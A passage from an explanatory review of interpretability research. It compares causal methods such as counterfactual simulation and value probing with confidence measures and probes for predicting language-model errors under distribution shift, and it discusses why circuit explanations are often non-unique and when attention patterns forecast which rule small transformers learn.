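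1. Take a dollar prompt with an item at $3, which fails only the lower-bound check. Copy in the lower-bound check from the lira run. The answer changes from "no" to "yes", so that check was true.
2. Take a dollar prompt with an item at $15, which fails only the upper-bound check. Copy in the upper-bound check from the lira run. The answer stays "no", so that check was not true.

The model said "yes" although one of its own checks did not support that answer. We therefore predict that the answer is wrong, as it is. In practice, researchers repeat the transplant with *k* familiar prompts and use the share that come out as expected:

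score = (1/*k*) Σᵢ 1[answer after transplant *i* = expected answer]

The expected answer here depends on the model's answer to the lira prompt, not on the correct answer. So the method can detect an answer that doesn't fit the model's internal state, but not a mistake in that state. For example, if the model had misread ₤12 as ₤2 at the upper-bound check, the check would have been true, both transplants would have produced "yes", and we would have wrongly predicted that the model would answer correctly.

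*Value probing* is cheaper. The researcher trains a simple classifier on the located directions, using familiar prompts, to tell "true" from "false". On a new prompt, the score is the probability of whichever value the classifier considers more likely:

score = maxᵢ *p*(*v*ᵢ | located activations)

A score of 0.98 means the variable clearly has one of its values. A score of 0.55 means the activations lie near the border between values, which suggests that the model has not made the check properly. This method needs no transplants, whereas counterfactual simulation needs *k* extra runs for every prompt. Unlike an ordinary probe for correctness, neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which is an advantage when a model rarely makes mistakes.

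### How the researchers scored the predictions

Both methods give each answer a score, but neither sets a threshold below which the answer should be distrusted. *AUC-ROC*, or AUC for short, doesn't require one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

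Huang and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers for every test. This makes the test harder in one respect, since assuming that the model is always right scores only 0.5. But a predictor with a good AUC can still give many false alarms when errors are rare. With lira signs, the model is right 91% of the time. A threshold that catches 80% of the wrong answers and flags 20% of the right ones would flag 72 wrong answers and 182 right ones out of 1,000 prompts.

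There were five tasks, each with two kinds of shift:

- *Price ranges.* The shifts replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign or added typos.
- *Names.* The model has to output the name that occurs only once in a sentence like the one about Mary and John. The shifts replaced American names with those of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese characters, or rephrased the question.
- *Countries.* The model completes an entry that pairs a city with its country. The shifts changed the language of the entry's labels or preceded it with two examples from a single country, Suriname.
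- *Multiple choice.* The questions come from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. The shifts replaced the labels A to D with "Alfa" to "Delta", or added a fifth option, "The correct answer is A".
- *Harry Potter.* The model receives a passage from the books and an instruction to pretend not to know them, and it is right if it doesn't give the source away. The shifts lengthened the passage or rephrased the question.

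These changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. For comparison, the researchers tested four measures of the model's confidence in its answer, as well as ordinary probes trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

### Results after ten shifts

The table gives the AUC on shifted prompts. The confidence column shows the best of the four measures for each shift. The probe uses the last token of the prompt, which is a common choice.

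| Task and shift | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, lira signs | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Price ranges, typos | 0.875 | 0.777 | 0.840 |
| Names, Chinese poets | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Names, rephrased | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Countries, new language | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Countries, Suriname examples | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple choice, new labels | 0.765 | 0.761 | 0.784 |
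| Multiple choice, extra option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts. Its lead was large with lira signs and Chinese names, but with typos and the rephrased Harry Potter question it was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

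Choosing a method by its score on familiar prompts can mean choosing the one that does worse on unfamiliar prompts. For price ranges, the probe scored 0.955 on prompts with dollar signs, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. With lira signs, the probe dropped to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation to 0.856.

Confidence was also sensitive to the choice of examples in a more detailed test with countries. When the two examples came from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence measure and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and the best confidence measure scored 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

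Across all ten shifts, counterfactual simulation averaged 0.86. The best single alternative, confidence in the first few tokens of the answer, averaged 0.72. Huang and colleagues report the difference as 13.84%, by which they mean percentage points. A stricter comparison takes the best score on each shift from any of the confidence measures or ordinary probes. Those scores average 0.80, which reduces the lead to 6 points. Nobody could know in advance which alternative would do best on a given shift, so the fair figure lies between 6 and 14 points.

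Value probing did much less well, averaging 0.75. The table's figures for counterfactual simulation come from a version that uses the model's actual answer, such as "yes" or "no", after each transplant. A simpler version, which uses the probability of the first few tokens, scored only 0.624 with lira signs, no better than confidence.

Part of the benefit comes from probing the location of the variable. In the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks, DAS located the variable at the last token of the prompt, where the ordinary probe was already applied. In the other three tasks the variable was elsewhere, and moving the same kind of probe to its location raised the average AUC from 0.70 to 0.81 over six shifts. Huang and colleagues conclude that the features that cause the answer are the most robust predictors of whether it is correct. However, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Causation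 Does Not Imply Correlation* that patterns observed without any intervention can also predict behaviour out of distribution, so prediction doesn't require causal evidence.

### When the method helps

This method requires researchers to know the algorithm already. Huang and colleagues took all five of theirs from earlier research, including a 2023 study that found the two price checks in another language model, Alpaca. They suggest that automated tools could eventually propose algorithms, and that a partial algorithm can be enough.

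Huang and colleagues' multiple-choice results show how useful a partial algorithm is for predicting errors. The known mechanism represents the position of the chosen option and turns it into a label, and it works the same way for law as for algebra. It doesn't cover how the model decides which option is right. In one example, a question about the degree of a field extension, the model correctly chose B (4) but answered "Delta" (6) after the labels changed. Checking the position variable might reveal confusion about labels, but we wouldn't expect it to reveal mistakes in algebra. On familiar multiple-choice questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below confidence at 0.810.

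Anyone who knows the full algorithm for a task can work out the right answer and check the model's output without examining its internals. This is true of comparing a price with two bounds and of finding the name that isn't repeated. On these two tasks, counterfactual simulation beat the best alternative by an average of 14 points, but a few lines of ordinary code would have done better. For countries and multiple choice, where checking an answer takes outside knowledge, the average lead was 3 points. The price and name tasks are therefore good evidence that the located variables carry information about errors, but weaker evidence that the method would be useful in practice.

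Counterfactual simulation also predicts less than the interventions on the number classifier did, because the researcher has to run the model on the shifted prompt before judging its answer. It could help a researcher decide which existing answers a person should check, but it doesn't forecast which shifts will cause errors. A low score doesn't indicate what mistake the model made, which matters little for a yes-or-no question but more for a task with 158 possible countries.

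A high IIA doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Huang and colleagues found that locations with a higher IIA generally had a higher AUC, but this relationship did not hold as IIA approached 1. Some early layers had a strong effect on the answer but predicted errors poorly. The researchers attribute this to the model computing these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. All ten shifts involved one model with 8 billion parameters. The team tested counterfactual simulation on a 13-billion-parameter model only with familiar prompts, and did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it required too much computation.

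### Tests on code and other later work

Finding out whether a program is correct usually requires running it. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then give a one-word verdict on whether each was correct. The verdicts were only moderately reliable, with accuracies between 57% and 74% when correct and incorrect programs were weighted equally. The researchers used DAS to find six directions that control the verdict. They then trained predictors on programs in one language, such as Python, and tested them on programs written in another language, such as Java, for different problems.

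| Method, AUC after a change of language | Qwen3-Coder-30B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.643 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.728 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.728 | 0.646 |

On Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. On gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. Transferring to a different benchmark was harder. When the researchers trained the methods on programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, all the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder scored between 0.45 and 0.49, below both chance and the 0.55 that confidence scored.

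Campos and colleagues also checked where the gain on Qwen3-Coder came from. Reading the six directions worked as well as transplanting them, so reading, which takes less computation, is enough here. The choice of directions mattered, since six random ones scored 0.48 to 0.61 and the learned ones scored 0.70 to 0.75. But most of the gain came from recognising problems on which the model tends to misjudge programs. When they compared programs for the same problem, every trained method scored about 0.62.

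On gpt-oss, directions from the layers where DAS worked best, with an IIA of 0.91 to 0.95, gave predictions no better than random directions did. A direction can control a verdict without containing any information about whether the verdict is right. The algorithm in this study is also simpler than the one for price ranges. Its only variable is the verdict, and it leaves out all the steps by which a model might work out whether a program is correct.

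Other researchers have tried to predict errors without a known algorithm. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, find the word that a model seems about to produce, push the model's activations along the matching direction, and increase the push until the meaning of the answer changes. If a small push is enough, they predict that the answer is wrong. Across three models and five sets of questions, the AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. The method applies to any question, but its scores are mostly lower than those of counterfactual simulation on tasks with a known algorithm. This comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. *Inside-Out* uses circuits in image models to predict a model's overall performance on unlabelled pictures from a new source.

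The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a competition announced in July 2026, gives entrants an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a model has solved and a description of a type of change to it. Entrants must use these to predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. In the organisers' first trials, a probe on the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method involved locating an algorithm, and it is unclear what algorithm a researcher would look for with olympiad problems.

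## Why both approaches can yield several incompatible explanations

Huang and colleagues tested only one algorithm per task, so others might have fitted their model equally well. Méloux and colleagues wanted to find out how many explanations can pass the usual tests, so they trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidates.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Their main example computes XOR, or "exclusive or". It takes two inputs, *A* and *B*, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. A familiar way to build XOR from simpler logic gates is

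*A* XOR *B* = (*A* OR *B*) AND NOT (*A* AND *B*)

For the where-then-what strategy, the researchers deleted every possible combination of parts from the network. If what remained still got every answer right, they called it a perfect circuit. They then tried to interpret each of its neurons as a logic gate, using a cut-off to count activations on one side as 1 and on the other as 0. An interpretation passes if the gates assigned to earlier neurons always determine which side of the cut-off a later neuron's activation falls on.

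The same neurons can pass with different gates. In a second XOR network, one circuit has 24 valid interpretations, including these two:

| Part of the circuit | Interpretation 1 | Interpretation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron P, first layer | NOT (*A* AND *B*) | NOT (*A* AND *B*) |
| Neuron Q, first layer | NOT (*A* OR *B*) | NOT (*A* OR *B*) |
| Neuron R, second layer | 1 if *A* and *B* are equal | *A* AND *B* |
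| Neuron S, second layer | NOT (*A* AND *B*) | *A* XOR *B* |
| Output | Reverses R | Copies S |

Both give the right output for all four inputs, but they locate the answer in different neurons. Other interpretations swap the roles of P and Q. With a cut-off of −0.003, P separates the input (1, 1) from the rest, so it computes NOT (*A* AND *B*). With a cut-off of 0.321, it separates (0, 0) from the rest and computes NOT (*A* OR *B*).

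P therefore has at least three levels of activation, depending on how many inputs are 1. Méloux and colleagues allowed only two-valued features, so they had to pick a threshold between these levels. An explanation in which P counts the 1s would cover both readings, so some of the conflict comes from the form of explanation they chose.

For the what-then-where strategy, they listed 56 formulas for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for each formula's intermediate steps in the second network. Four inputs give only 16 pairs of runs for each step, so a computer can try them all.

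Four formulas passed every test. One was the familiar formula above, and its step *A* OR *B* could be in either of two neurons. The four formulas form two pairs, and those within a pair differ only in swapping 0 and 1 for some steps. The formulas in one pair work out the answer and then redundantly combine it with *A* OR *B*. None of the four uses the other well-known formula, (*A* AND NOT *B*) OR (*B* AND NOT *A*), so the tests do exclude some explanations.

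| | Main example | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms that passed | 2 of the 2 tested | 4 of the 56 tested |
| Locations found for those algorithms | 159 | 12 |

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

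The number of explanations depended partly on training. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, though the decline stopped at about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

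### Rival explanations and new inputs

XOR has only four possible inputs, and the researchers tested all of them. Every perfect circuit therefore gives the same outputs, and there are no unfamiliar inputs on which the circuits could differ. Choosing between them doesn't affect predictions of the network's answers, but it matters to someone editing the network, who would change neuron R under one interpretation and neuron S under the other.

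An explanation that researchers have checked only on a sample of inputs may fail to predict behaviour on others. Suppose a spam filter has one part that detects scam links and another that detects blocked senders, and it flags an email if either part is active. In the familiar emails, scam links appear in every email from a blocked sender and in no others.

| Email | Full filter | Circuit with only the link detector | Circuit with only the sender detector |
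|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: link and blocked sender | flag | flag | flag |
| Familiar: neither | pass | pass | pass |
| New: link, unknown sender | flag | flag | pass |
| New: no link, blocked sender | flag | pass | flag |

Each one-detector circuit has zero error on familiar emails, however many the researcher tests, and each is wrong about one kind of new email. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two circuits are equally simple and the correct explanation, which includes both detectors, is more complicated.

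*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a network with the same structure and shows that further interventions can resolve the ambiguity. While the spam filter processes an ordinary email, a researcher could replace the link detector's activation with the one from a familiar scam email. The filter would then flag the ordinary email, and it would do the same if the researcher replaced only the sender detector's activation. The researcher could conclude that either detector is enough and correctly predict that the filter would flag both kinds of new email. The filter's answers to familiar emails couldn't establish this on their own, because a filter that required both a link and a blocked sender would have given the same answers.

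This works because the researcher already knows about both detectors. In a large network, a backup pathway might be active only in certain contexts, and *The Dead Salmons* treats finding the right interventions there as an open problem.

### Interventions that open a new pathway

An intervention can also have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output *y* through three hidden units:

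*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*, and *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The number travels through *h*₃. The unit *h*₁ tracks the input but doesn't affect the output. The unit *h*₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

We now run the network on 1 and copy in the state from a run on 5, but only along the direction that points equally towards *h*₁ and *h*₂. This changes the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ from 1 to 5 and leaves the difference *h*₁ − *h*₂ at 1, so *h*₁ = 3 and *h*₂ = 2, while *h*₃ is still 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction had stored the input, but the intervention produced it by activating *h*₂, a pathway that the network never uses.

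Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used Distributed Alignment Search to find a direction in one layer's neurons that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but the reduction fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. Patching a direction in the *residual stream* instead, the running total to which every layer adds its output, reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after a similar removal.

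Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the evidence and the test. They regard the suspicious direction as a failure to find any structure, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters because several components produce the answer together. Wu and colleagues also applied the removal test to *h*₃, which both sides agree carries the number. Patching 5 into *h*₃ gives an output of 5, but patching only the part of that direction that can affect the output gives 1.8, so the correct explanation would also fail the test.

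That is a good objection to using the removal test by itself, but it doesn't show that the direction through *h*₁ and *h*₂ is a good basis for forecasts. A monitor that read such a direction in a larger network would rely on activity that has no effect on the answer, and an unfamiliar input might change that activity without changing the answer. Such cases may be rare, since *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* found few signs of them in unmodified models.

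### Mappings that do the work themselves

Distributed Alignment Search looks for variables encoded along directions in a network's activations. A network could encode variables in more complicated ways, so a researcher might want to allow more flexible mappings between activations and an algorithm's variables. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without any limit on flexibility, every algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto every network that solves the task.

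The proof assumes that all the possible inputs could be listed, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer has some state that leads to each possible output. It also assumes that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and convert the result into a state that produces the required answer. The intervention then succeeds even if the network never computes those variables.

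This also happened in experiments with networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues took untrained language models from the Pythia family, with random weights, and tested an algorithm for the task with Mary and John that checks the order of the names. Flexible mappings reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, but linear mappings came close to that only in a fully trained model.

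Accuracy fell from perfect to low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the sentences used to learn the mapping. By contrast, the linear directions that Huang and colleagues located still predicted errors well after a change of names. The tasks, models and measures differ, but testing on unfamiliar inputs seems to be a good way to detect a mapping that has only memorised its examples.

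### Three replies

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique if they predict well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that use different quantities but make identical predictions. This seems right for forecasting behaviour, provided the rival explanations also make the same predictions for the inputs of interest.

It is unclear whether the two approaches yield incompatible explanations of real language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that changing the statistics of the example sentences produced different circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. These circuits were functionally interchangeable, so it would matter little which one a researcher chose. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make in their analysis, and the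 resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models, and found that alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If unfamiliar inputs make a model less sure, alternative explanations may be more common for those inputs, where predictions are most needed.

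A second reply is to restrict the mappings. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that the claim that a network implements an algorithm makes sense only relative to a set of permitted mappings. Linear mappings are the usual choice. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that encodes a variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues recommend the linear restriction only to researchers who have reason to expect linear encoding. The restriction rules out the mappings that make any algorithm fit, but it doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In the XOR circuits, each gate corresponded to one neuron with a simple cut-off, and there were still thousands of interpretations.

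The remaining proposal is to require several kinds of evidence, as Vilas and colleagues do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) suggests checking that a circuit stays the same across examples of a task and differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole components passed the first check and failed the second, while circuits made of individual neurons did the reverse.

*The Dead Salmons* recommends repeating an analysis on a network with random weights as a control. Its title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found "emotional" responses in a dead fish. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies. The control would also have exposed the flexible mappings that scored 100% on untrained models.

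*The Dead Salmons* also advises researchers to report every explanation that fits the evidence instead of picking one. This could help them avoid overconfident forecasts. If every such explanation of the spam filter predicted the same result for a new email, a researcher could forecast the filter's response with some confidence. If the predictions differed, that email would be worth testing.

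## Attention patterns that reveal which rule a model will follow

Li and colleagues studied 270 small transformers that classify bracket strings. The rival rules these models might follow disagree on unfamiliar strings, whereas rival explanations of an XOR network always predict the same outputs. The researchers tried to use each model's attention patterns on familiar strings to predict how it would classify unfamiliar ones.

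### Two rules for the same strings

Both of the main candidate rules depend on how deeply nested the string is at each point. If *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols, the depth is

*d*(*j*) = *o*(*j*) − *c*(*j*)

A negative depth means that a bracket has closed before anything opened it. For a string of *n* brackets, the rules are:

- *Counting:* answer "yes" if *d*(*n*) = 0.
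- *Nesting:* answer "yes" if *d*(*n*) = 0 and *d*(*j*) is never negative.

The training set contained 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets. Half were "yes" strings that satisfied both rules, and half were "no" strings that broke both. The unfamiliar strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but broke the nesting rule.

| String | Depth after each bracket | Counting | Nesting |
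|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar:(()) | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| Familiar: (()() | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | no | no |
| Unfamiliar:)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | yes | no |

The unfamiliar strings have the same symbols and lengths as the training strings and differ only in having a combination of properties that never appeared in training. Li and colleagues measured *nesting accuracy*, the share of these unfamiliar strings to which a model answers "no". A model that follows the nesting rule scores 100%, and one that counts scores 0%.

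### How the models divided

The researchers plotted the models so that those with similar answers to the unfamiliar strings lay close together. Most were spread between the two rules, but 12 formed a separate cluster. These 12 answered "yes" if the string began with an opening bracket and "no" otherwise. Their nesting accuracy was about 55%, because about 55% of the unfamiliar strings begin with a closing bracket. They gave almost identical answers to one another, so they were not guessing, even though their score was close to chance.

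The number of layers made a large difference. There were 90 models of each depth:

| Layers | Models with exactly 0% nesting accuracy | Models with at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 |

Most two-layer models came close to following the nesting rule, while three-layer models varied widely. Only three of the 270 models followed the rule on every unfamiliar string.

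The results also depended on *weight decay*, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that weights the task doesn't need tend to fade. With weight decay, every one-layer model learned to count, and two-layer models reached high nesting accuracy more reliably. The number of attention heads per layer had no significant effect.

The remaining variation came from chance. Li and colleagues repeated each combination of settings with different starting weights and different orders of the training strings. Changing only one of these could move nesting accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. So someone who knew exactly how a model had been trained might still not know which rule it had learned.

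### A rule left over from early training

The 12 models that judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol can't have done so during training. Every "yes" string begins with an opening bracket, but about half of the "no" strings do too, so the first-symbol rule would be right only about 75% of the time. These models must have classified familiar strings some other way, which no longer determined their answers on unfamiliar ones.

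Suppose, for example, that a network adds two numbers and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Its counting part contributes +0.5 when the input has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and −3 otherwise. Its first-symbol part contributes +1 when the input starts with an opening bracket, and −1 when it starts with a closing one.

| String | Counting part | First-symbol part | Total | Answer |
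|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar:(()) | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 | yes |
| Familiar: (()() | −3 | +1 | −2 | no |
| Familiar: )((() | −3 | −1 | −4 | no |
| Unfamiliar:)( | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 | yes |
| Unfamiliar: ))(( | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | no |

This network answers correctly on every familiar string, and it classifies every unfamiliar string by its first symbol. If we delete the first-symbol part, its answers on familiar strings stay the same, but it answers "yes" to every unfamiliar string, as a counting model would.

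Something similar seems to have happened in the real networks. Most one-layer models appear to have gone through a first-symbol phase early in training. Those trained with weight decay left this phase and ended up counting. All 12 models that kept the first-symbol rule had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues call the part of the network that produces this rule a *vestigial circuit*, one that was useful early in training but is no longer needed for the task.

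Tests on familiar inputs can miss a leftover circuit. In the invented network, ablating the first-symbol part changes no familiar answer, so a researcher would conclude that the part does nothing. Recording the total instead of the answer would reveal its effect, since the ablation lowers the total for "()(())" from 1.5 to 0.5.

### Heads that track depth

In the models with two or three layers, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that respond to depth. Each string finishes with an end-of-string token, and they examined how strongly each head attends from that token to each bracket. They used strings in which some positions have negative depth and others don't, and defined two types of head:

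- A *violation-detecting head* favours the positions with negative depth.
- A *sign-matching head* favours positions on the same side of zero as the final depth, with zero itself counted as non-negative.

In "())((", for example, the depths are 1, 0, −1, 0 and 1. A violation-detecting head would favour the third bracket, where the nesting breaks, while a sign-matching head would favour the other four, because the final depth is 1. A head counted as either type only if it showed that type's pattern on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

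Models that had such heads on familiar strings tended to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. This held even among models with the same depth and weight decay. Wherever those models diverged, the median nesting accuracy of models without such heads was no higher than the bottom quartile for models with them.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Li and colleagues added a test of their forecasts on models not used to build them. They built each forecast using 150 models and tested it on the other 120, repeating this with 50 random splits. They also withheld all 30 models that shared one combination of depth and weight decay. The AUC measures how well a forecast ranks nesting models above the others.

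| Basis of the forecast | AUC, random split | AUC, withheld combination |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random splits, the training settings alone gave the best forecast, without data from inside the models. The settings did badly in the other test, but this was almost inevitable because the 30 withheld models had the same depth and weight decay. The settings could therefore be used to rank them only by number of heads, which hardly matters.

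The second test is still informative because it isolates differences that the main settings can't explain. Attention patterns on familiar strings partly revealed which rule each run had reached by chance. Their AUC of 0.73 is well above guessing, but a forecaster who relied on them would often be wrong about an individual model.

A standard classifier given 15 general attention statistics did slightly better than the rule about violation-tracking heads. These statistics include the largest attention weight, the average position a head attends to, and the share of attention on the last tenth of the sequence, and none of them refers to depth or nesting. This makes it less clear that the explanation was what made prediction possible. Attention patterns contain information about a model's future behaviour, but the classifier could use it without anyone interpreting the heads as depth trackers.

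### Forming questions

The second test used 79 language models with six layers and about 19 million weights each. They differed essentially only in their random starting weights and data order. Each model read a statement and turned it into a question, which requires moving an auxiliary verb to the front:

- *Familiar:* "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?"
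- *Unfamiliar:* "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

In the familiar sentence, the first auxiliary is also the main clause's auxiliary, so a model could follow a rule that moves either one. On the unfamiliar sentence, the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences.

Li and colleagues looked in the first three layers for heads that attend to the main auxiliary when the model starts the question. Fifty-nine models had at least one such head, and those models were more likely to move the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences. The presence of such a head predicted the rule with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the general statistics. Because the models shared their training settings, predicting the rule from those settings would have been no better than guessing.

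The researchers call these heads "main auxiliary-detecting", but the main auxiliary always comes first in the familiar sentences, so a head that detects the first auxiliary would look the same on them. The evidence that the heads have something to do with sentence structure comes from comparing models on unfamiliar sentences.

### What happens when researchers flatten the attention

Li and colleagues tested whether depth-tracking heads cause nesting behaviour by making every head in a bracket model spread its attention evenly. This removes any effect of attention patterns, including depth-tracking ones. A transformer can check nesting with evenly spread attention, so the change won't necessarily harm a model that relies on other parts.

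In models with violation-detecting heads, flattening the attention lowered nesting accuracy, as we would expect if those heads help to enforce the nesting rule. In models with sign-matching heads, it raised nesting accuracy, so those heads seem to work against the rule. Even so, the two types of head predicted about equally well that a model would follow the rule.

Flattening all the heads at once can't show which one is responsible, because sign-matching heads might tend to occur alongside more important ones. Li and colleagues also ablated one head at a time, and the effects were weaker but in the same directions. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern gave the same result.

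The definition of a sign-matching head suggests an explanation. Every unfamiliar string ends at depth 0, which counts as non-negative, so these heads attend to positions where the nesting is intact instead of to the violation. On a familiar "no" string that ends at a negative depth, the same head would attend to the violation. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the heads may malfunction when the inputs shift. They also suggest another possibility, that the heads are by-products of learning the nesting rule. They doubt that the heads are leftovers like the first-symbol circuit, because weight decay makes the heads more common.

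The reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their attention on unfamiliar strings. But when they classified heads by their attention on familiar strings, as any real forecast must, ablation tended to lower nesting accuracy for both types. The heads behind the forecasts in the table may therefore be more causally relevant than the main result suggests. The question-forming models showed no reversal either, and ablating their auxiliary-detecting heads changed the average probability of the right auxiliary by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues describe the reversal as proof that such cases exist, and don't claim that it is general.

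Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average, and the size of a model's drop correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the models have backup circuits that compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that methods based on interventions handle such redundancy badly in general.

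### Prediction without a faithful mechanism

Li and colleagues conclude that an explanation can predict behaviour without describing the mechanism that produces it. Kaufmann and colleagues, an overlapping group, had made the same argument in 2024 with the bracket task. Stained fingers, for example, predict lung disease because smoking causes both, but cleaning the fingers doesn't treat the disease. Similarly, whatever leads a network to learn the nesting rule might also produce sign-matching heads.

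The researchers compare their approach to twin studies, which geneticists value even though the studies don't involve editing genes. They also call it *instrumentalist*, after the view in philosophy of science that the purpose of a theory is to predict observations, whether or not the things it mentions are real. On this view, the claim "this model has a hierarchical head" is useful if it improves forecasts, even if hierarchy isn't literally part of the mechanism.

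This challenges the usual low opinion of attention patterns as evidence. Lee and colleagues rate four families of interpretability methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and attention fails on all three. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes a four-layer transformer that copies bracket strings with over 96% accuracy but whose readable attention patterns are all misleading. A network can copy a symbol without using attention, because each position carries its own information from layer to layer. These are good reasons not to infer a mechanism from an attention pattern, but they don't rule out using the pattern as a statistical sign of which rule the model will follow.

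A statistical sign is reliable only while the correlation behind it lasts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that predictive success isn't guaranteed to extend to new data unless researchers have identified the causal structure behind it, and they cite probes that failed after a distribution shift. If smokers started wearing gloves, stained fingers would stop predicting lung disease, and only someone who understood the connection could foresee that. Likewise, a new architecture or training method could break the link between sign-matching heads and nesting, and researchers couldn't predict this from the correlation alone.

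The method also has practical limits. It needs many trained models, whereas a company deploying a large language model usually has one. Researchers also need to know the candidate rules, or at least have inputs on which those rules give different answers. Li and colleagues had to run other models on strings such as "())(" to learn which attention patterns go with nesting, and anyone who has those strings can find a new model's rule directly by running it on them. The forecast would be more useful if the unfamiliar situation were safe to test on small models and dangerous to test on a large one, but then the correlation would have to hold in the large model too. Li and colleagues warn that their patterns might apply less in large models, where individual heads may matter less.

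### Why causal features do better within one model

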